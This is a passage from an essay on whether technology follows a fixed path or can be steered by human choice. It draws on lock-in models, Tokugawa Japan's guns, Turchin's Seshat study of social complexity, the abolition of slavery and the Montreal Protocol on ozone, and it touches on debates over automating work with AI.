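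The differences between these regions are also large. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, notes that people in Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that porters could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas loaded their llamas but never hitched them to anything. Europeans were also slow to adopt the wheelbarrow, and drove carts for thousands of years before they used it much. The Incas also governed millions of people without any known writing, keeping records on knotted cords.

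Drago adds that the Greeks built a geared device for astronomical calculations in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Defenders of the fixed order can reply that such machines did eventually come back, but a claim that allows for a 1,500-year delay is little help in judging what people can decide in the next fifty years.

### Momentum and lock-in

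Even if people can choose between technologies at first, they may find it hard to reverse their choice later. The historian Thomas Hughes called this technological momentum, the tendency of large technical systems to become harder to redirect as investment and interests build up around them. He thought society shapes a young system more than the system shapes society, and that the balance shifts as the system grows.

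One of his examples is the German chemical company BASF. Before and during the First World War, it learned to make ammonia under very high pressure. When the war ended, it had expensive plants and specialists with too little to do, so it looked for other products that needed high pressure. It made methanol and then, after merging into the larger company IG Farben, petrol from coal. By the early 1930s oil was so cheap that the petrol lost money, but the company had invested too much to give up easily. In December 1933 it signed a contract in which Hitler's government guaranteed a price for the fuel.

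Shocks can still change the direction of a mature technological system. American carmakers had spent decades building large engines, but they made their cars much more efficient after the 1973 oil embargo, when petrol prices rose and Congress set fuel standards.

The economist W. Brian Arthur explained in 1989 how a technology can become dominant through increasing returns, which means that it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. A popular design attracts repair shops, spare parts and trained workers. Suppose that two designs, A and B, compete for two equally common kinds of buyer, who arrive in random order. If *a* people have already bought A and *b* people have bought B, the designs are worth this much to the next buyer:

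| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who prefers A | 10 + 0.5*a* | 8 + 0.5*b* |
| Buyer who prefers B | 8 + 0.5*a* | 10 + 0.5*b* |

At first, everyone buys the design they prefer, A or B. But if chance puts A five sales ahead, that lead is worth 2.5 points to the next buyer, more than the 2 points by which some people prefer B. From then on, everyone buys A. Each design is equally likely to win, and it takes 25 sales on average for one to do so.

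Lock-in of this kind counts against the idea that technology follows a single fixed path. A wins half the time and B wins the other half, even though the designs and the buyers' tastes are the same every time. If real technologies behave like this, "physical constraints and economic incentives" do not determine which one people adopt.

Lock-in doesn't put anyone in control either, because the order in which the buyers arrived determined which technology won. But somebody who understood the market could have changed the outcome. A government that wanted B to win could have bought five of them on the first day. If it had waited until A was 50 sales ahead, it would have had to buy 55. Governments usually know least about a technology when it is easiest to redirect, a dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

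Nuclear power may be a real example of an early choice shaping later technology. The United States Navy chose reactors cooled by ordinary water for its submarines in the 1950s, and the experience engineers gained helped the same type dominate power stations around the world. Some engineers think a gas-cooled design might have turned out better with the same investment. Economists also often cite the QWERTY keyboard, but Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found little good evidence that its best-known rival is faster. They argue that harmful lock-in is rare, because anyone who can see a much better technology has a reason to invest in it. This is a fair objection to the claim that people get stuck with bad designs, but it matters less to whether technology follows a fixed path, since two equally good designs can still lead to different futures.

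### When rivals force each other's hand

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe separates how far technology develops independently of people's choices from how far it shapes society. Technology can shape society even when people choose how it develops. In a well-known example of Winner's, the New York official Robert Moses built low bridges over the roads to Long Island's beaches to keep out buses, and with them poor and Black visitors. Historians have disputed the story, but if it is true, the bridges shaped society because an official had decided that they should.

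Dafoe also thinks scholars disagree partly because they work at different scales. Someone who studies the bicycle in the 1880s finds racers, women and worried parents arguing over the size of the front wheel, and can easily imagine a different outcome. Someone who compares whole societies over several centuries sees most of them acquiring guns, railways and tax offices. Both can be right if competition eliminates many alternatives over time.

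He calls his proposed mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Like Murphy, he thinks that societies whose technologies and institutions make them richer or stronger in war displace the others. They can also frighten their rivals into copying them, often through a prisoner's dilemma, so the surviving societies end up with similar technologies and institutions.

This mechanism explains much more than the fixed order of inventions does, because a society can't ignore a rival's cannon just because its own people don't want cannons. But the stream metaphor hides the mechanism's limits. It works only where competition is strong, and it favours only what adds to wealth or power, so societies can still differ in religion, family life or voting rights where these have little effect on either. *Technocalvinism* emphasises this room for difference, and so does another reply, *Water Above the Ocean*,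 an essay by a self-described technodeterminist. It cites the Amish, who still live without much of modern technology. But the Amish live in the United States, whose army protects them whatever technology they use.

Barnett and colleagues cite several failed restrictions as evidence that people cannot hold back a useful technology. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printing but could not stop Protestantism from growing. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. In all three cases, some authorities tried to restrain people who wanted the technology and could get it elsewhere. These failures are good evidence that one government can rarely keep a technology from its rivals, but much weaker evidence about what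 governments could do if they all wanted the same restriction.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is a test case for Dafoe's mechanism, because it went from intense military competition to almost none and back. According to the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. Rival warlords were fighting for control of the country, and smiths were copying the guns within about two years. By 1592, when Japan invaded Korea, gunners made up around 30 per cent of its forces.

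The Tokugawa family then defeated its rivals and ruled Japan from 1603 until 1867. It concentrated gunmaking in a few towns, required official approval for gun orders and limited foreign trade. The town of Sakai had 82 gunsmiths at its peak but only about 20 by 1715. Noel Perrin, an English professor, made the story famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), in which he argued that the Japanese had turned back to the sword and lived almost without guns for over 200 years. If that were true, a society would have chosen to give up a superior weapon.

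Japanese historians reject Perrin's account. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) summarizes their findings from local archives. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect crops from boar and deer. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, five times as many as the domain's warriors had. After a large uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them. People kept their guns but mostly stopped shooting at each other. The government threatened to wipe out any village that used guns in a dispute over land or water, and lords and protesting villagers seem to have had an informal understanding that they would not fire on one another.

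So Japan kept its guns, but its armies stopped improving them. Historians disagree about how deliberate this was. Peace alone would have reduced demand for new muskets. The blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* quotes a partial defence of Perrin by Alexander Astroth, who thinks the government caused the decline in gunmaking by keeping guns from the regional lords, which removed its own need to produce them. If he is right, the government escaped an arms race, though it did so by dominating its rivals.

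The arrangement lasted as long as foreign powers stayed away. Some Japanese officials began to study Western gunnery around 1840, when they heard that Britain was defeating China. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships, two of them steam-powered, to demand that Japan open its ports. The government soon lifted its ban on building large ships, and it and the regional lords bought modern rifles and artillery. They used these weapons against one another in the civil war of 1868–69. The new rulers then created a Western-style conscript army.

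Weapons stagnated when military competition stopped and advanced quickly when it returned, which fits Dafoe's mechanism well. A single case can't establish a general law, particularly when a government was also suppressing gunmaking, but the speed of the reversal is hard to explain if people had simply lost interest in better weapons. Still, Japan's rulers did hold back military technology within their own borders for more than two centuries, though they had no control over what engineers were doing in Europe. Worldwide restraint would not face this particular danger, because no outside power could arrive with better weapons, as Commodore Perry did.

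### Steering the order and the form

Drago argues that people can change the order in which technologies arrive, and how they work, by putting money and talent into some before others. He doesn't claim that they can stop every technology. A defense can be built without first building a stronger weapon, so people who see a danger coming can work on the protection first. Nick Bostrom called this approach differential technological development in a 2002 paper on existential risks. It requires no ban, and one country or foundation can begin without waiting for others.

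Renewable energy is Drago's best example. Barnett and colleagues say that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas could replace it. Drago replies that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, until governments paid people to create one. Solar panels have become roughly 20 per cent cheaper with every doubling of cumulative production. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price to about 11 per cent of the original. Private buyers had little reason to pay for the early doublings, so governments in Japan, Germany and elsewhere subsidised them.

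This is a strong reply because it means people can sometimes remove the economic advantage that seemed to make a technology unavoidable. But it may not apply to every technology. Solar panels can replace coal because both supply electricity, while a cheap and reliable defence against a new weapon may not exist. Drago also overstates the success of renewables when he says they supply close to half of all electricity. The worldwide share is nearer a third.

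He accuses Barnett and colleagues of making a claim that no evidence could refute, because they could call a technology's advantage decisive whenever people develop it and not decisive whenever people hold it back. The Mechanize essay does set aside human cloning because the benefits would take decades to appear, and it treats nuclear weapons as the real test. That distinction is reasonable, but it is testable only if its defenders say in advance how large and how quick an advantage has to be to count as decisive.

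The dispute matters to both sides because they are building different kinds of AI. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to win in the long run. They compare a vacuum, which needs a person in every room, with robots that could clean a thousand rooms by themselves. Drago thinks AI that assists people could stay competitive for a long time, since workers who want to keep earning would pay for it and their use would help improve it. He worries that they won't be able to afford it if automation comes first. That would be the kind of lock-in Arthur described, and it would make the next few years unusually important.

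Both sides have a commercial interest in being believed. Mechanize sells automation, and its essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds the personal AI he recommends. These interests don't show that either side's argument is wrong. Drago thinks it is inconsistent to recruit people for something inevitable, but Barnett and colleagues say only that automation will inevitably arrive and that people can still hasten it. They want to hasten it because it could bring medical cures to billions of people now alive. If a few years matter that much, people who can hasten or delay automation have influence over something important.

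*Water Above the Ocean* makes a similar point with the end of the British Empire. According to the essay, Britain was bound to lose America, India, Canada and Australia sooner or later. Yet Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Looking only at the final result would hide this difference. The essay also warns that delay harms people, such as those who will die on the roads if unions hold up self-driving cars. Anyone deciding whether to delay a technology therefore has to weigh such harm against the harm that more time to prepare could prevent.

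## Was the long run of history shaped by choices or by environment and selection?

Dafoe's argument covers one kind of change, in which military rivals force one another to adopt new weapons. Other writers have tried to explain why societies in most of the world grew larger, more unequal and more tightly organized over the last ten thousand years. Many of them give people's decisions only a small role.

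### Production and material conditions

Karl Marx gave the best-known explanation of this kind in the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859). A society's productive forces are its tools, skills and raw materials, while its relations of production determine who owns them and who works for whom. Marx thought societies have the relations that suit their productive forces, and that law, politics and religion support those relations. As the forces grow, the old relations begin to hold them back. For example, a feudal lord who ties peasants to his land keeps them out of the new workshops in town. Eventually a class that would gain from different relations overthrows the old ones.

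People make choices in this account, but their material situation pushes those choices in one direction. The difficulty is explaining why relations that help production should prevail. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended Marx's theory in 1978, argued that such relations exist because they help production. Jon Elster objected that a benefit can't bring about its own cause without some mechanism. Selection could be that mechanism, if societies that hold back production lose to neighbours that don't.

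The anthropologist Marvin Harris also gave priority to material conditions but put more emphasis on population. In *Cannibals and Kings* (1977), he argued that growing populations work their land harder until they deplete it, and must then find a new way to produce food or face collapse. He explained many customs in similar terms. Indian farmers in a drought are tempted to slaughter their cows, but a family that does so cannot breed oxen for ploughing when the rains return. Harris thought the Hindu ban on killing cows lasted because it protected farmers from this mistake.

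Harris concluded that free will and moral choice had so far barely affected the direction in which societies evolved. His examples don't support such a strong claim. Almost any lasting custom has some material benefit if one looks hard enough, and Harris usually looked for the benefit after he knew which custom had survived.

### Geography and copying

The geographer Jared Diamond asked why Spaniards conquered Mexico and Peru rather than the reverse. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), he traced the answer to the plants and animals that people on each continent had available. He counted the large wild mammals that might have made useful livestock:

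| Region | Candidate species | Species people domesticated |
|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and North Africa | 72 | 13 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 51 | 0 |
| The Americas | 24 | 1 |
| Australia | 1 | 0 |

Livestock gave Eurasians meat, ploughing, transport and cavalry. It also gave them infectious diseases. Eurasians developed some resistance to these diseases, which later killed most of the people they met in the Americas. Crops spread more easily across Eurasia because the continent runs east to west, so places far apart have similar seasons.

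If Africans had succeeded as often as Eurasians, they would have domesticated about nine species. They readily adopted cattle and sheep once these arrived, so a lack of interest in herding seems unlikely to explain the shortfall. European settlers later tried to domesticate zebras and largely failed, which suggests that the animals were the obstacle.

Geography explains much less about differences within Eurasia. One of Diamond's own examples is China, which sent huge fleets across the Indian Ocean until 1433, when a change of power at court ended the voyages. A single government ruled the whole Chinese coast, so one decision was enough to stop them. Europe was divided, so Columbus could take his plan to several courts until one accepted it. Diamond attributes China's unity partly to geography too, but the Chinese court still chose to end the voyages.

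Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed a more general theory in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). People learn most of what they know by copying others, especially the successful and the majority. Copying introduces variation, and variants that help people prosper attract more imitators. Customs also spread when groups that practice them conquer, absorb or outgrow other groups.

Joseph Henrich uses the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days. A cook who skipped the slower steps would still remove the bitter taste and notice nothing wrong, because low doses of cyanide take years to cause illness. The full procedure works even though the people who follow it probably couldn't have worked out why. They reliably get a good result without the feedback that Chin and colleagues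 consider necessary for control.

Planning can be part of this kind of selection, since a lawgiver's design is another variant that others may copy. But planning often fails. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* points to many societies that shrank because they did not develop institutions for governing a larger area. Still, increases in complexity have been more common than decreases.

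### How farming spread

Murphy cites farming as a change nobody decided on, and it shows how these causes can combine. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* reports that farming began independently in about a dozen regions, all after the last ice age. Richerson, Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming had been practically impossible during the ice age because the climate was dry and changed too abruptly for crops. They thought that once the climate settled, competition made farming compulsory in the long run.

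Farming began in small steps. Foragers who already gathered wild cereals started sowing some of the seed and stayed nearby to guard the crop. Mothers who no longer had to carry small children between camps could have the next child sooner. Suppose a valley could feed 100 foragers, and they took up farming and grew in number by 15 per cent each generation. No one would have noticed much change in a lifetime, but within 17 generations the valley would have more than 1,000 people. Foraging could then feed fewer than one in ten of them, so the rest could not go back even if they wanted to.

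People might well have preferred foraging to farming, because the skeletons of early farmers are often shorter than those of foragers and show more signs of disease. But farmers were more numerous. They spread from Anatolia across Europe at an average of roughly one kilometre a year, and ancient DNA shows that they replaced or absorbed most of the foragers they met.

Foragers had some choice. People on the coast of Denmark, where fish and seals were plentiful, lived within reach of farmers for over a thousand years and traded with them before taking up farming around 4000 BC. Their decision delayed farming there but didn't stop it elsewhere. If most of the world's people in 8000 BC had preferred to remain foragers, a few farming groups could still have outgrown them.

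### Turchin's test of 17 explanations

Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, thinks war between societies did most to make them large and complex. He argues that badly organized societies lose wars, and that the survivors tend to have bigger populations, stronger central government and more specialized officials. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues tested this theory against its rivals in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022).

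The researchers used Seshat, a databank that records more than 100 features of past societies. Their sample covered 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. They measured each society's scale (its population, territory and largest settlement), the number of levels in its hierarchies, and the sophistication of its government. They then tested which of 17 predictors in one century helped forecast these measures in the next, after accounting for how complex the society already was.

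| Explanation | Examples of predictors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Yields, years since farming began | Supported |
| States grow because they are useful | Irrigation, roads, markets, money | No consistent effect |
| Size itself demands more government | Population, territory | No effect |
| Conflict within societies | Class divisions, storable grain | No consistent effect |
| Religion | Moralizing gods, human sacrifice | No consistent effect |
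| War between societies | Variety of weapons and armour, iron and cavalry | Strongest support |

Turchin and colleagues compared more than 100,000 combinations of predictors, using a score that penalizes each extra term. The best models that combined farming with the usefulness of the state scored 23 to 63 points worse than those that combined farming with war. By the usual rule of thumb, a model that scores 10 points worse than another has essentially no support.

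Their equation for a society's scale *S* in the next century is

*S*ₜ₊₁ = −0.24 + 1.2*S*ₜ − 0.04*S*ₜ² + 0.10*A* + 0.00002*L* + 0.16*W*

plus a random error. Here *A* is the yield in tons per hectare, *L* is the number of years since people in the region began farming, and *W* is 0 without iron and cavalry and 2 with both. Each extra point of *S* means a society about ten times larger. Take a region that has farmed for 3,000 years and harvests one ton per hectare. Without iron and cavalry, a society there tends towards a scale of about 4.6. With them it tends towards 6.0, which makes it over 20 times larger, and it covers about two thirds of the difference in the first four centuries.

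This matches the historical record fairly well, because very large empires arose in the main regions of Eurasia three or four centuries after cavalry did. Farming's effect was slower, and the most common gap between its adoption and the first state of at least 100,000 square kilometres was two thousand years. In 23 per cent of the regions where farming was common by 500 BCE, no state of that size had formed by 1500 CE.

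The rulers of these states did not choose the conditions they competed under. Stateless people on the steppe north of the Black Sea invented mounted warfare, which spread from there. *Rise of the war machines*, a related study, finds that world population, links between regions, iron and horses predict advances in military technology, while the features of individual states play no major role.

Still, some people did want states to grow. Four or more chiefdoms ruled the Hawaiian Islands before Captain Cook's expedition arrived in 1778. Soon after Western weapons became available, one ruler, Kamehameha I, used them to unite the archipelago. Many chiefs had shared this ambition but lacked the means. In the equation, his determination would be part of the random error.

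The study's main weakness is that iron and cavalry spread across connected regions in roughly the same era. The 35 regions are therefore not independent tests, and anything else that spread along the same routes could have caused part of the effect.

### Missing data

Researchers have also questioned Seshat itself. In 2019 members of its team argued in *Nature* that people came to believe in moralizing gods only after their societies had grown to around a million people. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that 490 of the 801 data points on such gods, or 61 per cent, were missing and that the team had counted them all as evidence of absence. When Beheim and colleagues left out the missing values or filled them in by standard methods, moralizing gods came before the growth in social complexity.

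The team retracted the paper. The corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, reports that the main findings survive. In *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)* (2020), scholars from the Database of Religious History raised serious concerns about how Seshat codes historical evidence. Turchin pointed out that the first author of that response heads that database, which he called a rival project. Six of Beheim's co-authors also work on the database and declared this as a competing interest.

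These criticisms don't apply directly to the 2022 study, because swords and city walls survive in the ground, while beliefs usually leave no trace until somebody writes them down. Turchin and colleagues also handled gaps in the data with multiple imputation, repeating the analysis with different plausible values. But few independent checks exist. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical work on history, counts eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which use Seshat.

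### Hanson on drifting values

Turchin's data end in 1900. Hanson argues that selection between cultures has since become too weak to keep them adaptive. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that cultural evolution works only with enough variety and selection to outpace changes in the environment and a culture's own internal drift. According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, he thinks those conditions no longer hold because there are far fewer distinct cultures than a few centuries ago, and war and famine eliminate fewer of them.

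If 20 of 1,000 separate peoples adopt a custom that leaves them with too few children, they dwindle while the other 980 carry on, but if a world culture that includes nearly everyone adopts it, hardly anyone is left to carry on without it. Hanson considers low birth rates his main example, and expects that insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, could eventually replace the present world culture. In the Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says old people discover that even their culture's seemingly deepest values have changed within their lifetimes. A reader of his blog, Overcoming Bias, compares the idea to evolutionary mismatch, in which a once-helpful trait becomes harmful.

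Hanson is probably right that selection between cultures has weakened. But weaker selection gives people more room to choose their values for other reasons. To establish that values merely drift, he would have to show that people's arguments for changing them make little difference. A culture can also be highly adaptive without being good, as one that lived by slave raids could be. According to a summary on Bored Reading, a site that collects blog posts, Hanson thinks most possible solutions to drift would give humanity little conscious collective control over its future.

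### Popper and Sandberg on predicting history

The philosopher Karl Popper rejected the idea of laws of history in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because anyone who could state a future theory today would already have it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

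This is a strong argument against detailed prophecy but a weaker one against the theories above, because a broad outcome may not depend on which ideas people have. A forecaster in 1850 could not have described the telephone but might have guessed that people would find faster ways to communicate. Popper himself allowed conditional predictions in social science, such as how prices will change if a harvest fails.

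Sandberg defends humanity's collective agency. He draws on Popper to answer what he calls the macrohistorical argument, that humanity follows general laws whatever its members intend. He compares humanity, on this argument, to a gas, which has a definite temperature and pressure because the unpredictable movements of its molecules average out. Similarly, if a million people each tossed a coin, the share of heads would nearly always be within about 0.1 percentage points of 50%.

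But people often copy one another. If everyone in the crowd copied the first person's result, one toss would decide all million results. Sandberg gives the example of an earthquake, which probably begins when one crystal grain slips under strain and moves its neighbours. Geologists know roughly how often large and small earthquakes occur, but microscopic events determine when the next one comes and how large it is. People can also build institutions that continue to affect events. In 1944 delegates at Bretton Woods set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and made the dollar the world's reserve currency. Sandberg attributes the result to the ideas of those particular delegates and a fair number of chance events at the meeting.

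Small events don't always average out. Bretton Woods is a debatable example, because the United States had by far the largest economy in 1944 and the dollar would probably have dominated under many other agreements. Even when a small event does set off a large change, it doesn't control the direction of that change.

### The abolition of slavery

The abolition of slavery is a better test of whether people can deliberately change the long run of history. Slavery existed in most of the ancient world and flourished for thousands of years. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast that before the eighteenth century people challenged particular practices, such as the enslavement of Native Americans, but no movement tried to abolish slavery everywhere. Enslaved people had always tried to escape or rebel.

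In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery for economic reasons: the profits of its Caribbean colonies had declined, and free-market ideas had spread after American independence. According to *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023), research in the 1970s disproved the first claim by showing that the Atlantic slave economy remained lucrative well into the nineteenth century, but the second claim has held up better. The most influential of these studies was Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977). Brown adds that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

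Brown thinks most people who thought about slavery could see that it was wrong, but they accepted it as part of how the world worked rather than acting against it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, he says the American Revolution turned slavery into a political issue because British and American politicians each blamed the other side for it. In 1787 a small group in London, with Quakers at its core, founded a society to end the slave trade. Hundreds of thousands of Britons signed petitions, and they had little to lose by signing because the plantations were overseas. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

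In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that abolition was not inevitable, relying heavily on Brown. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown stresses the unusual moment, while MacAskill stresses the choices activists made in it. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill credits moral change while neglecting revolution, war and payments to slaveowners. The objection is fair, since enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom by force, the United States ended slavery through a civil war, and Britain paid its slaveowners £20 million.

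It is still uncertain how contingent abolition was. Brown told 80,000 Hours that the nineteenth-century changes were very unlikely, but in *Asterisk* he makes the weaker claim that today's consensus against slavery was not inevitable, and says he isn't calling it unlikely. He thinks the improbable step was the emergence of a movement, and that success became far more likely once one existed. He also concedes that historians have not settled how industrialization and abolition were connected. *Reclaiming Moral Capital* quotes MacAskill's equally cautious claim that abolition was "at least arguably" significantly contingent.

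An event that is unlikely in any one generation can still be likely to happen eventually. If each generation had a 20 per cent chance of producing a successful movement, the chance of getting one within six generations would be 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 per cent. Brown's evidence that slavery could have lasted into the twentieth century is therefore weaker evidence that it could have lasted indefinitely. But the chance per generation might have fallen over time, for example if slaveholders had grown richer and bought more influence.

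The fact that a movement could easily have failed does not show that it was in control of anything. Brown thinks British antislavery would have developed differently if Thomas Clarkson, its leading organizer, had died of smallpox at six. Clarkson's survival mattered to the movement, but nobody ensured it in order to bring about abolition.

The abolitionists' later campaigns are clearer evidence of control, because they formed a control loop in Chin and colleagues' sense. The abolitionists had expected slavery to decline once the trade ended. When it didn't, they proposed a register of enslaved people to detect smuggling, then pressed for milder treatment, then for gradual emancipation, and finally for immediate emancipation.

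Abolition came from one powerful state's partial control over a worldwide practice and from many people who fought slavery where they lived, not from humanity acting as a whole. Brown says no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force, though Haiti seems an obvious exception. British diplomats and warships pressed Portugal, France and others to give up the slave trade. Brown also says that none of the British campaigners really asked enslaved people what they wanted for themselves. By the twenty-first century, every country had outlawed slavery.

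### Choice within limits

Selection may have limited which historical courses could last, even if it never determined a single course. *The two types of society* sorts societies in the Seshat data into groups and supports the view that ecology and social evolution restrict societies to a finite number of forms. Many rulers would have liked more territory, but after cavalry spread, the largest empires stayed at around three million square kilometres for nearly two thousand years, until gunpowder raised the limit.

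These limits concern size and organization and leave much else open. Turchin and colleagues did not test whether a society had to keep slaves to grow. They found that human sacrifice had no consistent effect on how large or complex a society became, so a ruler who abolished sacrifice probably would not have put his state at a disadvantage.

A choice that does weaken a society can also last if the society is strong enough to absorb the loss. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that suppressing the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income each year for sixty years. Britain remained the world's leading naval power throughout. A poorer country with a hostile army on its border might not have survived the same decision.

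## Has humanity ever deliberately changed a global outcome?

Abolition owed a great deal to British diplomats and warships, so it is weak evidence that humanity can change a global outcome together. A convincing case of issue-level control should meet four conditions:

1. People around the world, or governments acting for them, share a goal.
2. Nearly every state whose conduct affects the result takes part.
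3. The result would not have come about anyway.
4. When something goes wrong, the participants notice and correct it.

Broad participation distinguishes control by humanity from control by a few powerful states. The other conditions follow from Chin and colleagues' definition of control, which excludes inevitable outcomes and requires people to monitor the effects of their actions. Establishing what would have happened anyway is usually hardest, because nobody can observe the same period without the treaty.

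### How governments protected the ozone layer

Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans from the 1930s because the gases don't burn and hardly react with anything. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains that the gases circulate near the ground for decades. When they reach the upper stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, and each chlorine atom can destroy ozone repeatedly. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning each spring. The lowest reading of the year fell from 194 Dobson units in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994. At ground-level pressure, 100 units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick.

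In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments committed to little more than research. The Montreal Protocol, adopted in September 1987, required rich countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments also agreed to review the targets as the science developed. In 1990 they decided that rich countries should stop using CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

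The Montreal Protocol barred its members from trading CFCs with non-members, and later from importing refrigerators and other products that contained them from those countries. China and India held back because hundreds of millions of their citizens did not yet own a refrigerator. They joined in the early 1990s, after rich countries promised to pay the extra cost of the alternatives through a Multilateral Fund. Donors gave the fund a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Every state has ratified the protocol, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that none has withdrawn.

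Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat. Governments responded with the Kigali Amendment of 2016, agreeing to cut HFC consumption by 80 per cent by 2047. The World Meteorological Organization expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century.

### Detecting illicit production

The best evidence of correction concerns CFC-11, a gas used in making insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so its concentration in the air should have fallen faster and faster as old stocks ran out, but after 2012 the decline slowed. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that emissions had risen by about a quarter, probably because somebody in East Asia was making the gas again. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency then found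 Chinese foam factories that admitted using it. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China.

The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level. No other state had to impose sanctions. But the illicit production went on for about six years before anyone publicly reported it, and scientists could locate part of it only because monitoring stations happened to be downwind. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery.

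The protocol still exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, meaning ingredients for other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that production would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the leakage at about 3.6 per cent, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. If nothing changes, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. Scientists have identified the mistake, but governments have not yet closed the exemption.

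### Would the ozone layer have recovered anyway?

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulates a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3 per cent a year. In the model, 17 per cent of the world's 1980 ozone is gone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics falls to almost zero in the 2050s. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin has more than doubled during summer in the northern mid-latitudes, where most Europeans and North Americans live.

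These results depend heavily on the growth rate. Production that grows by 3 per cent a year increases tenfold in 78 years, the time from the signing of the protocol to 2065. All-geo's *It's official*, a geologist's review of the study, points out that the model also ignores the effect of the extra CFCs on sea temperatures, although CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases.

A more important limitation is that nobody in the simulation reacts as the sunburn gets worse. In reality, the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had moved to ban most CFC spray cans by the end of the 1970s, before there was any treaty. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the first cuts after Montreal were no larger than governments would have made out of self-interest. It is therefore fairer to compare the treaty with a world in which each government acted alone. Rich countries would probably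 have cut their emissions in that world too, but China and India would have had little reason to give up cheap refrigerants at their own expense, and manufacturers could have moved to countries without a ban. The treaty probably still achieved a great deal, though much less than the simulation implies.

The ozone layer's recovery is well under way. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* summarizes the 2022 scientific assessment, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. In November 2026, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* reported that researchers estimate the ozone hole will recover in the 2070s. The hole's size in a single year is little guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was unusually small, but NOAA (2026), the American weather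 and oceans agency, ranked the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years and attributed its size to a powerful polar vortex. NOAA scientists estimate that the same weather would have produced a hole one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had remained at their 2000 levels.

### Was ozone too easy?

Sceptics can object that almost nobody had to give up anything. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and people could keep their refrigerators once those companies found another gas to put in them. DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It stood to profit from selling patented substitutes at a higher price, and a worldwide ban would stop rivals from undercutting it with the old product.
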